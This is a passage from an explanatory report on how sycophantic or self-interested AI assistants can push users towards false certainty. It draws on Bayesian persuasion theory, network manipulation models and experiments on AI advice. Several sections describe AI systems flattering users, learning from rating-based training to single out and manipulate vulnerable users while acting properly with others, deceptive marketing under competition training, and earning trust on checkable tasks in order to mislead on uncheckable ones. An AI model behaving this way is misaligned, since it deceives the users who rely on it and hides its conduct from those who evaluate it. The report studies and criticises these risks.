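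Chandra and colleagues argue that their ideal users are as robust as people could be, so if these users are vulnerable, real people probably are too. This is doubtful for the naive user, because ordinary departures from Bayes' rule can protect people. For example, the conservatism and base-rate neglect that Kovach and colleagues estimated would keep a user's confidence well below 99%, however often the assistant agreed with her. A person who reasons badly but suspects flattery may also do better than a perfect reasoner who doesn't suspect it.

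In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) reran the model with 50-round conversations. The spiral rate for naive users with an inventing assistant was 44.5% at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1, much as in the original. For informed users, it stayed below 0.2% throughout. He ran only 800 to 1,500 conversations at each setting for informed users, so 0.2% is at most about three conversations. That is too few to confirm or rule out the small increases that Chandra and colleagues found with 10,000.

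### Small risks and many people

Small increases could still matter because so many people use these assistants. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. The ceiling also applies to each claim separately. A user with a 0.5% risk on each of 100 unrelated questions would have a 39% chance of becoming sure of at least one falsehood. Some of these errors would also occur with an impartial assistant, so sycophancy is responsible only for the additional errors. The model can't show how many real users would be affected, because its rates depend on settings that the researchers chose for illustration.

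Users also pass on what they believe. In Konigsberg's extension of the model, the user talks to a friend for ten rounds after talking to the assistant, and the friend assumes the user is an ordinary honest source. At π = 1 with an inventing assistant, the friend of a naive user ends up 11.4 percentage points less confident in the truth than if the user had consulted an impartial assistant. The difference is 9.8 points for the friend of an informed user. Konigsberg concludes that informed users protect themselves but hardly protect the people they talk to, and compares them to asymptomatic carriers of a disease.

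But the two differences have different causes. An informed user who hears only flattery stays near 50%, so she has nothing to tell her friend, who also ends up near 50%. The friend misses out on knowledge that an impartial assistant would have supplied. The friends of naive users average about 50% too, but half of them have talked to someone who is convinced of the falsehood, and these friends end up at about 35% on average. Only the naive users spread false beliefs. When the user was informed and the assistant factual, Konigsberg found no measurable loss for the friend. This fits the idea that an informed user still learns something from selected truths.

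### What the model leaves out

The user in the model hears only from the assistant. Other sources would help a naive user. If half the evidence she saw came from impartial sources and was as strong as the assistant's answers, a sycophancy rate of 0.8 would have the same effect as one of 0.4, and her tipping point would rise from 52.5% to 65%. If about four-fifths came from impartial sources, she would have no tipping point. Both results assume that she doesn't choose those sources because they agree with her.

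The model also leaves out the consequences of being wrong. A real user might check a drug interaction more carefully than a fact about coffee, but the simulated user never decides whether to check. The 99% threshold represents the point at which she might act on a false belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination. Many people would act with much less confidence, and four net confirmations are enough to raise a naive user's confidence from 50% to 84%.

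The simulated user states a definite opinion in every round, even when her belief is at 50%, so the model leaves out users who ask neutral questions and give the assistant no opinion to agree with. The assistant contradicts her only when an impartial answer goes against her. Companies could train an assistant to look for the strongest evidence against a user's stated view, but neither strategy in the model does this. The model's impartial answers are also better than those of a real fixed source, because they draw on new, independent evidence in every round and have no lasting bias.

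The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* adds that the model reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question, and that nobody knows how often such spirals happen with real people. Its headline overstates the method, since the results come from simulations, not a proof. In the simulations, sycophancy is enough to cause spirals under the stated assumptions. Records of real conversations and experiments with sycophantic assistants could show whether it does so in people.

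### A model with two stable beliefs

In the model of Chandra and colleagues, a belief stays where the evidence has left it. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add a pull back towards the user's own baseline, much as Friedkin and Johnsen did for averaging. They write her belief as x, the logarithm of her odds on the delusional view, so that x = 0 means 50%. If she has no initial leaning either way, the belief changes at the rate:

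a·x − 2r·sinh(x)

The first term is the assistant's feedback, which pushes her further in whichever direction she already leans. The second is the pull back to 50%. The function sinh(x) is close to x when x is small but grows exponentially when x is large, so the pull eventually exceeds the feedback and keeps her belief from moving all the way to certainty. The feedback strength a is the product of how strongly the assistant echoes her and how much she responds to flattery.

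Near 50%, the expression is roughly (a − 2r)·x. If a is below 2r, any small leaning fades and her belief returns to 50%. If a is above 2r, a small leaning grows until her belief settles at one of two stable points, one on each side. The condition resembles the lock-in threshold of Qiu and colleagues in that a product of two strengths decides the outcome, so reducing either one can be enough to prevent the trap. With r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1, and solving the equation gives these values:

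| Feedback strength a | Where her belief in the delusional view settles | Steady outside pull needed to free her (model's units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | None |
| 1.5 | 16% or 84% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 10% or 90% | 0.90 |

The last column is the model's main addition. Once a user has settled on the false side, weak outside evidence lowers her belief a little but leaves her there. Evidence above a certain strength removes the false stable point, and her belief moves to the true side. The required strength nearly triples when a rises from 1.5 to 2, so evidence that would have freed her early on may not be enough after the feedback has grown stronger. Ghosh and colleagues describe the trapped beliefs as "unshakeable", but a trapped user could still have considerable doubt, because the feedback would have to be almost eleven times the threshold to produce a belief of 99%.

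The two models also predict different outcomes when a user stops consulting the assistant. Under Bayes' rule, her belief doesn't change until she gets new evidence. In the model of Ghosh and colleagues, the feedback drops to zero and her belief gradually returns to its baseline without new evidence. A study that followed people after they stopped consulting their assistant could help decide between the models.

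Ghosh and colleagues assume that awareness works, because they model an informed user as someone who hardly responds to flattery. Chandra and colleagues instead derived the effect of awareness from what the user can learn. A factual assistant that selects sources to suit the user adds to the feedback strength. The researchers also propose detecting sycophancy by starting several separate conversations nearly undecided, leaning slightly one way or the other, and seeing whether the assistant supports both sides. Ruth could do this on the topic of coffee in a few minutes. The test would reveal answers that depend on what she says, but not a lasting bias.

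Nobody has yet tested this model on data. Ghosh and colleagues chose its parameters for illustration rather than fitting them to people's beliefs. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fits a related kind of model to real chat logs, and a version in which the user and the chatbot influence each other fits significantly better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence of a feedback loop, but it doesn't test whether beliefs have two stable points or how much outside evidence it takes to move someone from one to the other.

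## Theory: when a source can manipulate those who rely on it

The sycophantic assistant in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues had no stake in what its user ended up believing, but other sources do. If the company behind Ruth's assistant earned a commission on every packet of magnesium tablets, it would profit from her confidence in them whether or not they work. In this report, a source manipulates a user when it deliberately chooses what to say so that the user ends up with beliefs that serve the source and that an impartial account would not have produced. How much a source can manipulate a listener depends mostly on how the listener reasons about the source.

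### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied how much a self-interested source can influence a perfectly rational listener who knows its aims. In Bayesian persuasion, the source tries to change what the listener does by choosing what evidence she will see, using a rule she knows.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts only if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to order and which witnesses to question, and he must by law report whatever he finds. If he learns nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the guilty 30%.

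The prosecutor wins more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get a "guilty" result. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she knows that such a result is right half the time. That just meets her threshold for conviction, so she convicts all 60.

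No investigation can make the judge convict more than 60% of the time. Her model of how the investigation produces reports is correct, so the average of her possible beliefs after the report must equal her prior of 0.3. She convicts only at beliefs of 0.5 or more, and her other beliefs cannot be below zero. If she convicts with probability x, her average belief is at least 0.5x, so 0.5x ≤ 0.3 and x ≤ 0.6. In general, the limit is the prior divided by the threshold.

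The 1-in-99 ceiling on false certainty is the same limit in another form. With a prior of 50% and a threshold of 99%, the source does best by endorsing every true claim and one in every 99 false claims. A source that knows its listener well can reach the ceiling this way, so the ceiling cannot be any lower.

The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge no more or less accurate overall. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the investigation, she is also right about 70 defendants, 30 of them guilty and 40 innocent. An impartial investigation would have made her right about all 100. An assistant that used this strategy to sell supplements would be recognisable because its "no" would be completely reliable, while its "yes" would be barely reliable enough to act on.

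The prosecutor benefits because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when her belief in guilt reaches 50%. Evidence of innocence doesn't hurt him, since she would have acquitted anyway. If she instead set a fine in proportion to her belief in guilt, the average fine would depend only on her average belief, and no choice of evidence could raise it.

### Many consultations instead of one

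The limit stays the same when a user consults the same assistant for weeks, even though it has many chances to influence her, as long as she is correctly specified and acts once at the end. However many answers she gets, her expected belief after the last one equals her prior, so the probability that she ends at 50% or above is at most 60%. The limit also holds if she acts the first time her belief reaches 50%, because her expected belief when she stops still equals her prior.

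Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, identifies the other updating rules under which a source also gains nothing by spreading out its evidence. Roughly, these are the rules that lead a person to the same belief whether she processes several pieces of evidence together or one at a time. Bayes' rule does this, and so does Grether's rule when d = 1, whatever the value of c. The source therefore has no reason to spread out evidence for a user whose only error is to underuse it.

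The prosecutor must also report his findings honestly, but no law requires an assistant to do so. A source without that obligation can sometimes persuade just as well. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the source chooses which result to disclose. The listener takes this selection into account and can still reach the same beliefs as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, provided that silence leads her to the action the source likes least. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) studies a source that only talks, over a long series of questions, and never observes what the listener does. If the source wants the same action whatever the truth is, it achieves exactly the full persuasion payoff.

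A long record of a source's advice can replace a legal duty because the listener can compare how often the source recommends something with how often a recommendation would be justified. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant about many sleep supplements, knowing that 30% of them work, and it recommends 90% of them. She can work out, without testing any, that at most a third of its recommendations are sound.

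### An averaging user with the same prior and threshold

Now suppose the listener averages her current belief with what the source tells her. She also starts at 30% and acts at 50%, and her reliance weight β is 0.1. If the source tells her at every consultation that the claim is certainly true, her belief rises to 37%, 43%, 49% and then 54%. She always crosses the threshold at the fourth consultation, whether or not the claim is true, so the source needs no evidence to make her act. A correctly specified listener would ignore a source that calls every claim certain.

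| Belief at which she acts | Most often a source can get a correctly specified listener to act | When an averaging user acts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% of cases | 4th consultation, in every case |
| 70% | 43% | 9th |
| 90% | 33% | 19th |
| 99% | 30% | 41st |

Caution protects the first listener almost completely, since at a threshold of 99% a source can hardly do better than tell her the truth, but it only delays manipulation of the second. A source also gains by exaggerating to an averaging user, because it would need eleven consultations to get her past 50% if it put the probability at 60% instead of 100%.

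A pull back to her starting opinion, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, can keep her from reaching the threshold, but only if it is strong. With β at 0.1, she must give her original reasons a weight above 0.25 at each consultation, which is two and a half times the weight she gives the source. She might also notice that the source never says no and stop listening, but the averaging rule does not include this possibility.

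A source could try to change the weight that others give it. For the user above, doubling β to 0.2 would halve the number of consultations needed, from four to two. Förster and colleagues model a group whose members average one another's opinions and can spend effort on manipulating how much others trust them. In these networks the effects are less one-sided, and the manipulated person may even gain influence over the group's long-run opinion.

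### Exploiting smaller departures from Bayes' rule

Users who don't average can also be vulnerable. Kobayashi's main example is the same judge with base-rate neglect. She discounts her earlier belief at every update, even when the prosecutor tells her nothing, so it drifts towards 50%. He can wait until it is close to the threshold before presenting his investigation.

The exponents that Kovach and colleagues estimated for people with AI advice, c = 0.51 and d = 0.78, show how much a source could gain by waiting. With a judge who has these exponents, a single investigation produces convictions in at most 49% of cases, fewer than with a Bayesian judge, because this judge responds weakly to new evidence. The maximum rises to 78% after five empty reports and 93% after ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of steps grows. Kobayashi calls such extreme outcomes unnatural in some contexts and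 suggests limiting the number of steps or using a different rule. People who hear "experts disagree" ten times may well not forget their doubts as the formula requires.

A conservative user may also move a fixed part of the way from her old belief to the one Bayes' rule gives. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) proves that a source can gain by spreading evidence out for such a listener, even when its payoff rises in proportion to her belief. Suppose Anna starts out 50% sure that magnesium works and always moves halfway. A conclusive trial takes her to 75% if magnesium works and to 25% if it doesn't. If the news was good, the source presents a second conclusive trial, which takes her to 87.5%. If it was bad, the source presents nothing more. Her belief, averaged over the two outcomes, is now 56%, although every trial was genuine. Another trial would move her closer to the truth in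 either case, and the source gains by presenting one only when it would raise her belief.

Correlation neglect, the mistake of treating correlated signals as independent, gives a source even more power. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) proves that a source with an unlimited number of signals can lead a listener with this bias to any belief it chooses, and can choose a different belief depending on the truth. If the source wants the listener to hold the same belief whatever the truth is, it only needs to send copies of a single signal.

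A source might say yes to every supplement that works and to six in seven of those that don't. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 7/6, so it raises a 30% belief that a supplement works to only 33%. But a user who counts each repetition as new evidence reaches 52% after the sixth yes. Since the source says yes about 90% of all supplements, it gets her to act in 90% of cases instead of 60%. With 59 repetitions, it could get her to act in 99% of cases.

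### Planted evidence that looks like any other

In the models so far, the listener hears only the source. *When Is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?* (Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2022) studies people who also follow the news and talk to one another. A "principal", such as a firm or a government, wants them to believe something false, for example that a safe vaccine is risky. Each person receives organic signals, which point to the truth more often than not, or at worst carry no information. The principal can pay to send a chosen person additional signals, which always support the falsehood. The recipient cannot tell the two kinds apart.

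Suppose organic news is right 70% of the time, and a targeted person gets three planted items for every five organic ones. On average, only 3.5 of those eight items favour the vaccine. She takes them all at face value and applies Bayes' rule, so the belief she forms from the news approaches certainty that the vaccine is risky. Any ratio above two planted items for every five organic ones would eventually have this effect. She then takes a weighted average, with weight θ on what she has concluded from the news and the rest on her neighbours' beliefs.

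Mostagir and colleagues call a person manipulated if interference leads her to act wrongly when she would otherwise have learnt the truth and acted correctly. Someone who would have been mistaken anyway does not count as manipulated.

Their most surprising result about θ is that people who give moderate weight both to their own evidence and to others' views can be the easiest to manipulate. Suppose two sisters, Ruth and Anna, and a pharmacist all talk to one another. The pharmacist knows that the vaccine is safe and never changes his mind. Each sister divides the weight left over from her own news equally between the other two people. The sisters would each refuse the vaccine if they thought the chance that it was risky was above 10%. Reaching one person costs the principal one and a half times what one refusal is worth to it, so targeting Ruth is profitable only if it also leads Anna to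 refuse.

| Weight on own news (θ) | Ruth's belief that the vaccine is risky | Anna's belief | Refusals from targeting Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 6% | 1 |
| 45% | 49% | 13% | 2 |
| 90% | 90% | 5% | 1 |

At a low θ, the pharmacist's knowledge dominates what the sisters hear from each other. At a high θ, Ruth is thoroughly misled, but Anna barely listens to her. In between, Ruth believes enough of the planted news to be misled, and Anna listens to her enough to be misled too. In this example, the principal profits only if θ is between about 22% and 73%.

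The advantage of a high θ depends on the cost of reaching people, and an AI assistant can reach one more person at very little cost. If the cost were close to zero, the principal would target both sisters, and they would be safe only with a θ below about 5%. Middling values of θ are therefore probably no longer the most dangerous when planted evidence arrives through an assistant. Users are worse off the more weight they give to what they have "found out for themselves" by asking it.

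### What informed neighbours can do

People like the pharmacist are stubborn agents who are right. In a group where everyone talks to everyone and gives each person the same weight as her own news, belief in the falsehood settles at 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of informed people. That is 50% with one informed person, 25% with three and 10% with nine, even if the principal targets everyone else. The size of the group doesn't matter, because uninformed members only pass on the same mixture of planted news and informed opinion.

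In sparse networks, preventing manipulation depends on both how many people are informed and where they are. If people stand in a ring and each gives equal weight to her own news and to one neighbour, the number of informed people has to grow in proportion to the population, and they have to be spread out evenly. An informed friend does little to protect someone whose other friends all hear the planted news and mostly talk among themselves.

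An earlier version of the paper tested this on a map of who gives advice to whom among 144 people in an Indian village. When the one informed person had seven contacts, the principal could not profitably mislead anybody, but when the informed person had only two, the principal could target 67 people and mislead everyone else but three. These results were calculated from the network, and nobody measured what the villagers believed.

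In that version, Mostagir and colleagues modelled the informed people as Bayesians who knew the network, watched their neighbours' beliefs and suspected that the principal might be interfering. In the long run, these people almost surely avoided manipulation. The later working paper replaces them with people who know the truth from the start, and the 2022 article's abstract matches the working paper. This change makes the network results easier to follow, but leaves out the more encouraging finding that a person can detect manipulation by reasoning well. Siderius, Mostagir and Ozdaglar's 2019 slides, *Reputation and Manipulation in Social Networks*, define manipulation differently again. A person is manipulated if she keeps responding wrongly to the principal's actual strategy and the principal benefits. This definition makes no comparison to a world without interference.

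### Why scepticism may not help

In the later working paper, people can also doubt their news. Each person estimates how likely the source is to be truthful, revises that estimate by talking to others, and gives her news less weight the less she trusts the source. Mostagir and colleagues show that this is equivalent to lowering θ in the original model. Scepticism can therefore make things worse. If both sisters start with a θ of 90% and come to trust their news half as much, their θ falls to 45%, and the principal can now profit by targeting Ruth.

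A sceptic who gives less weight to the news gives more to her neighbours, so the effect of her scepticism depends on what they believe. A person who dismisses all news can still be misled by less sceptical friends. If everyone is sceptical enough and at least one person knows the truth, manipulation fails. When reaching people costs almost nothing, more scepticism always brings beliefs closer to the truth. An AI assistant most resembles this last case, so the finding that sceptics can still be misled is a poor argument against doubting one. It does suggest that a user who doubts her assistant should ask someone who doesn't rely on it.

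Scepticism in this model is also only an opinion that people share. Nobody compares the source's claims with what turns out to be true.

### Earning trust where users can check

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it when she hears it. If the truth comes out later, the source can build a reputation. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) describes a listener who doesn't know whether her adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may tell the truth for a long time while little is at stake, then deceive her once the stakes are high enough. He can exploit his reputation only once, because the deception shows her that he is an enemy.

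Ruth can check her assistant's grammar corrections but not its advice about supplements. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues carried their trust in a source from one subject to another. If Ruth does the same, the assistant could gain her trust by correcting her grammar accurately and then use it to mislead her about supplements. Because she can't check that advice, it could keep misleading her.

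Suppose Ruth thinks her assistant is equally likely to be honest or to be working for a supplement company. An honest assistant is right about supplements 90% of the time, and a commercial one recommends all of them. Ruth thinks a new supplement has a 30% chance of being good, and she will buy it if her estimate reaches 50%. The assistant's recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1.7 and raises her estimate to 43%, so she doesn't buy it. If she had first checked ten of the assistant's grammar answers and found them all correct, and she believed a commercial assistant would have had a 20% chance of getting each one wrong, she would have become 90% confident that hers was honest. The same recommendation would then have had a likelihood ratio of 4.8 and raised her estimate to 67%, so she would have bought the supplement.

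She wrongly assumes that a commercial assistant would be careless about grammar. If she knew that it would be as accurate as an honest one, the ten correct answers would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they would not be evidence of honesty and her trust would stay at 50%. Reputation therefore protects well against an incompetent source, but much less against one that chooses where to be reliable.

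An honest source can also withhold the truth to protect its reputation. Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) shows that an adviser who wants only what is best for the listener may do this when the truth is what a biased adviser would say. An assistant whose makers were afraid of seeming to sell supplements might refuse to recommend one that works, and the user would lose information even though nobody was trying to mislead her.

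### Could an assistant learn to manipulate without anyone intending it?

In all these models, somebody has an aim, but a company that trains its assistant on users' ratings may give it one by accident. This training makes the assistant more likely to give answers like those that users rated highly. Users usually rate an answer before they know whether it was right, so a wrong answer scores as well as a right one if it leaves them equally satisfied.

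Suppose 70% of users give candid answers a thumbs-up, while answers that encourage a bad plan get one from 90% of vulnerable users and 40% of everyone else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an assistant that encouraged everyone would see its approval fall to 41%, and training would discourage it. An assistant that could recognise the vulnerable users and encourage only them would get 70.4% approval. Training would favour that pattern as long as the assistant mistakenly encouraged fewer than about 1.4% of the other users. A company that looked only at average approval would see a slight improvement.

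Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on the approval of simulated users, and the models reliably learnt to manipulate or deceive to get it. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learnt to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Further safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

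Those were small models of their time, and the result shows what such training can produce, not how often commercial training does so. The result gained weight in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the one that kept sycophancy in check. There was no sign that the sycophantic model was steering anyone towards a particular belief.

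Later in 2025, El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* extended the work on simulated users from approval to competition by training models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media readers. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Because the audience was again simulated, the experiment shows what the training rewarded but not whether people would have believed the claims.

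Whether this counts as manipulation depends on what "deliberate" means. Nobody at the company has to choose the outcome, and it is debatable whether a trained model chooses anything deliberately. But if the model's answers vary with what a particular user can be led to approve, she faces much the same problem as the judge does with the prosecutor. She is worse off in one way than the judge, who knows what the prosecutor wants, because she can't look up an aim that even the company doesn't know about.

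### The conditions behind these results

Five conditions recur in these models. No result requires all of them, and each matters for a particular reason.

- No independent check. Sobel's enemy loses his influence as soon as the listener discovers a lie, and informed neighbours can defeat the principal of Mostagir and colleagues. The averaging user who starts at 30% would never quite reach 50% if she consulted, equally often and with equal weight, a second source that always put the probability at zero.
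- A false model of the source. This is what lifts the prosecutor's limit from 60% to 90% with six repetitions of one answer, and to 100% with an averaging user.
- Knowledge of the user's current belief. The prosecutor designs his investigation for a prior of 30%. If the judge's prior were really 20%, a "guilty" result would take her only to 37%, and she would never convict. An assistant often has this knowledge because users tell it what they think.
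- Heavy reliance. An averaging user with a β of 0.02 crosses the threshold at the seventeenth consultation instead of the fourth, which may be later than she ever gets. In the network model, a very small weight on news that the principal can corrupt protects her entirely, provided that her neighbours are equally cautious and someone among them knows the truth.
- Hidden aims. If Ruth knew that her assistant recommended every supplement for the commission, its recommendations would not move her at all. But the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor wants and still convicts 30 innocent people in every 100 cases, so disclosing a source's aims limits its power without removing it.

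## Experiments: how far AI advice and its repetition move a belief

The number of consultations a source needs to mislead a user depends on how far each answer moves her belief, which experiments can measure. In the usual design, a participant reports a belief, receives advice, and reports her belief again. She is paid according to how close her reports were to the truth.

The payment rule has to reward participants for reporting what they actually believe. Kovach and colleagues offered a $6 bonus, and the chance of winning it was one minus the squared distance between a report and the truth (1 if the person pictured was over 21, 0 if not). A participant who is 70% sure that the person is over 21 has a 79% chance of the bonus if she reports 70%, a 75% chance if she reports 50%, and a 70% chance if she claims to be certain. The researchers paid for one report drawn at random, equally likely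 to be from before or after the advice, so participants had no reason to be careless with their first report.

### Weight on advice

When the advice is a number, researchers often summarise its effect as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (second report − first report) / (advice − first report)

Suppose Anna puts the chance that coffee delays sleep at 20%, hears 80% from her assistant and then reports 26%. She has moved 6 of the 60 percentage points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.1. For a single consultation, this is her reliance weight β. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals her first report, and researchers can't calculate it directly when the assistant answers only yes or no.

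An average weight can also be misleading. If ten people have an average of 0.1, each may have moved a tenth of the way toward the advice, or one may have adopted it fully while nine ignored it. Repeating the advice would gradually persuade all ten in the first case, but might never move the nine in the second.

Since the 1990s, psychologists studying human advice have usually found that people give it less weight than their own first opinion. Researchers later disagreed about how people treat advice from algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed the human alternative ("algorithm aversion"). Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm ("algorithm appreciation"). These results conflict less than they seem to,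 because people in the 2015 study had seen the algorithm make mistakes, which gave them a reason to trust it less.

The label matters less in more recent data. In a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, laypeople received identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Kovach and colleagues re-examined the experiment and found that people updated their beliefs similarly under both labels. They call this evidence suggestive. If it holds up, most of people's caution towards AI advice is caution towards advice in general.

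### What 377 people did with an AI's verdict on a face

Kovach and colleagues ran an experiment with 377 participants, all living in the United States. For each of 160 faces, participants gave a first probability and then saw a message that the person was "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". The message included a reminder that they didn't have to change their answer. After excluding 68 rounds that ran out of time, the researchers had 60,252 pairs of beliefs.

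On average, beliefs moved 7.0 percentage points towards the verdict. But in 78.6% of the pairs the belief didn't change, so the average move in the remaining pairs was about 33 points. Thirty-two participants never changed an answer. If a belief above 50% counts as a judgment of "over 21", participants were right about 61.8% of the faces before the verdict and 66.2% after it, while the AI was right about 76.3%. Most participants would have done better by copying the AI every time.

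The size of the move depended on the belief a participant already held, in three ways:

- When the verdict confirmed an extreme belief, almost nothing happened. Participants who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 changed their answer by less than one point on average after an "over 21" verdict.
- When the verdict contradicted an extreme belief, the move was large. Participants who gave a probability of 10% or less went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% after "over 21". Those at 90% or more fell from 97.6% to 77.6% after "under 21".
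- When the verdict contradicted a belief within ten points of 50%, the move was only about 8 points.

The researchers also estimated where confirmation stops having an effect. On average, an "over 21" verdict no longer changed beliefs that were already above 62%, and an "under 21" verdict no longer changed beliefs that were already below 31%. These thresholds describe the group better than individual participants, since only 46.7% of them showed a clear zone of no change for both verdicts.

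Bayes' rule predicts nearly the reverse. If errors were independent, the likelihood ratio would be 2.75, and an "over 21" verdict should raise a belief of 2.5% to about 7% and a belief of 45% to 69%. Participants overreacted when their initial belief was extreme and underreacted when it was in the middle. The conservatism that Kovach and colleagues found when they fitted Grether's rule is therefore an average of the two.

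Moving far from an extreme belief may still have been sensible. People who are right about 62% of faces have little reason to be 97.5% sure of one, and being contradicted is a good opportunity to notice their overconfidence. The researchers calculated that updating was most valuable in these cases.

The thresholds also matter for the sycophancy model of Chandra and colleagues, in which each agreement multiplies the user's odds until she is 99% sure. If agreement stops having any effect at around 62%, her confidence would stop rising well before that. However, participants saw only a verdict, without reasons, while a chatbot that agrees with a user usually gives her an argument as well.

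### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Of the participants, 188 learnt that the AI was right about 76% of the time, that it outperformed most humans, and who had built it. With each verdict, they also saw the AI's success rates for people over and under 21. The other 189 knew nothing about the AI.

The information had little effect. When participants were asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, the informed group said 68.2% on average and the uninformed group 67.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The informed group was closer to the truth about "over 21" verdicts, but both groups showed the same three patterns and had similar thresholds.

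Participants who thought the AI was more accurate gave its verdicts more weight, and those who were more confident in their own first judgments gave its verdicts less. So a general accuracy figure may fail because it hardly changes what people believe about the AI. It also leaves out how accurate the AI is on the particular face they are judging.

Because of that gap, no single Bayesian answer exists, even for the informed group. Each participant has to make her own assumption about how the AI judges faces like the one she sees. Suppose a participant is 45% sure that a heavily made-up woman is over 21, and the AI says "over 21". If she thinks make-up always leads the AI to say this, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 45%. If she thinks the AI is right about such faces 95% of the time, she should go to 94%. If she thinks it is usually wrong about them, her belief should fall.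 Depending on what she assumes, she could justify any answer between 0 and 100%.

Whatever a Bayesian assumes about the source, she still can't raise a probability of exactly zero, yet participants who started at the ends of the scale moved furthest. Some who reported 0% may have meant 1%, but that explains little of the movement. Going from 2.5% to 31.8% requires a likelihood ratio of about 18, while participants estimated that the AI was right 67% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 2. A Bayesian could update this way only if she thought the AI was most reliable on the faces she felt surest about.

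### Which rule fits the changes?

Kovach and colleagues compared three kinds of rule. One of them, the quasi-Bayesian rule, is their version of Grether's. It multiplies odds, so it predicts small changes in belief near 0% and 100% and larger ones in the middle.

The contraction rule, which Ke, Wu and Zhao proposed for learning from a "black box", moves the user's belief a fixed share of the way towards one belief that represents the AI's verdict. It has the same form as the averaging rule. For the verdict "over 21", the best fit was a weight of 0.30 on a representative belief of 85%. The rule's weakness is that it predicts that anyone who starts above 85% will become less sure when the AI agrees with them.

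Inertial updating avoids this. The user finds the belief closest to her own that is compatible with the verdict, then moves part of the way towards it. "More likely over 21" is compatible with any belief from 50% up, so someone at 70% doesn't move, while someone at 10% moves towards 50%. The fitted weight on that closest belief was 0.56. In a more flexible version, each verdict has its own boundary, and the best fit for "over 21" was a boundary of 68% and a weight of 0.41.

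Putting the fitted values into each rule gives these beliefs after an "over 21" verdict:

| | From 2.5% | From 45% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants (approximate) | 32% | 53% | 95% |
| Bayes' rule, independent errors | 7% | 69% | 98% |
| Quasi-Bayesian | 10% | 62% | 95% |
| Contraction | 27% | 57% | 92% |
| Inertial, boundary at 50% | 29% | 48% | 95% |
| Inertial, fitted boundary | 29% | 54% | 95% |

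The researchers fitted each rule to 70% of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times. The inertial rule with fitted boundaries had the smallest error every time. It captured 95% of the variation predictable from the prior and the verdict, compared with 91% for each of the other two non-Bayesian rules and 42% for the quasi-Bayesian one.

A flexible rule can fit data well without explaining anything, so the researchers also fitted each rule to artificial data. The simple inertial rule, which has only one adjustable number, fitted these data much worse than the other rules did. Its success with real participants is more impressive because it could easily have failed to fit their data.

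Kovach and Tserenjigmid helped develop inertial updating, though they preregistered the test on held-out data. The result is also less clear for individual participants. In a direct comparison, the inertial rule with fitted boundaries described 62% of them better, and the quasi-Bayesian rule described the other 38% better.

The quasi-Bayesian rule and the inertial rule with fitted boundaries can give very different results when a user hears the same verdict repeatedly. Suppose she starts out 20% confident that the person pictured is over 21. Under either rule, one "over 21" verdict takes her to about 40%. If she applied the same rule to each repetition, ten verdicts would take her to 93% under the quasi-Bayesian rule but just under 68% under the inertial rule, and further repetitions would never take her past 68%. Participants received only one verdict per face, so the experiment can't show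 which of these would happen.

### Two readings of the same X-ray

Radiologists also make poor use of AI advice, despite having far more expertise than people guessing ages. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether a radiologist saw the AI's advice, which gave a probability for each medical condition, and whether she saw the patient's clinical history. They treated the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct diagnosis.

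The AI distinguished sick from healthy patients better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probability estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve them. Offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to these effects.

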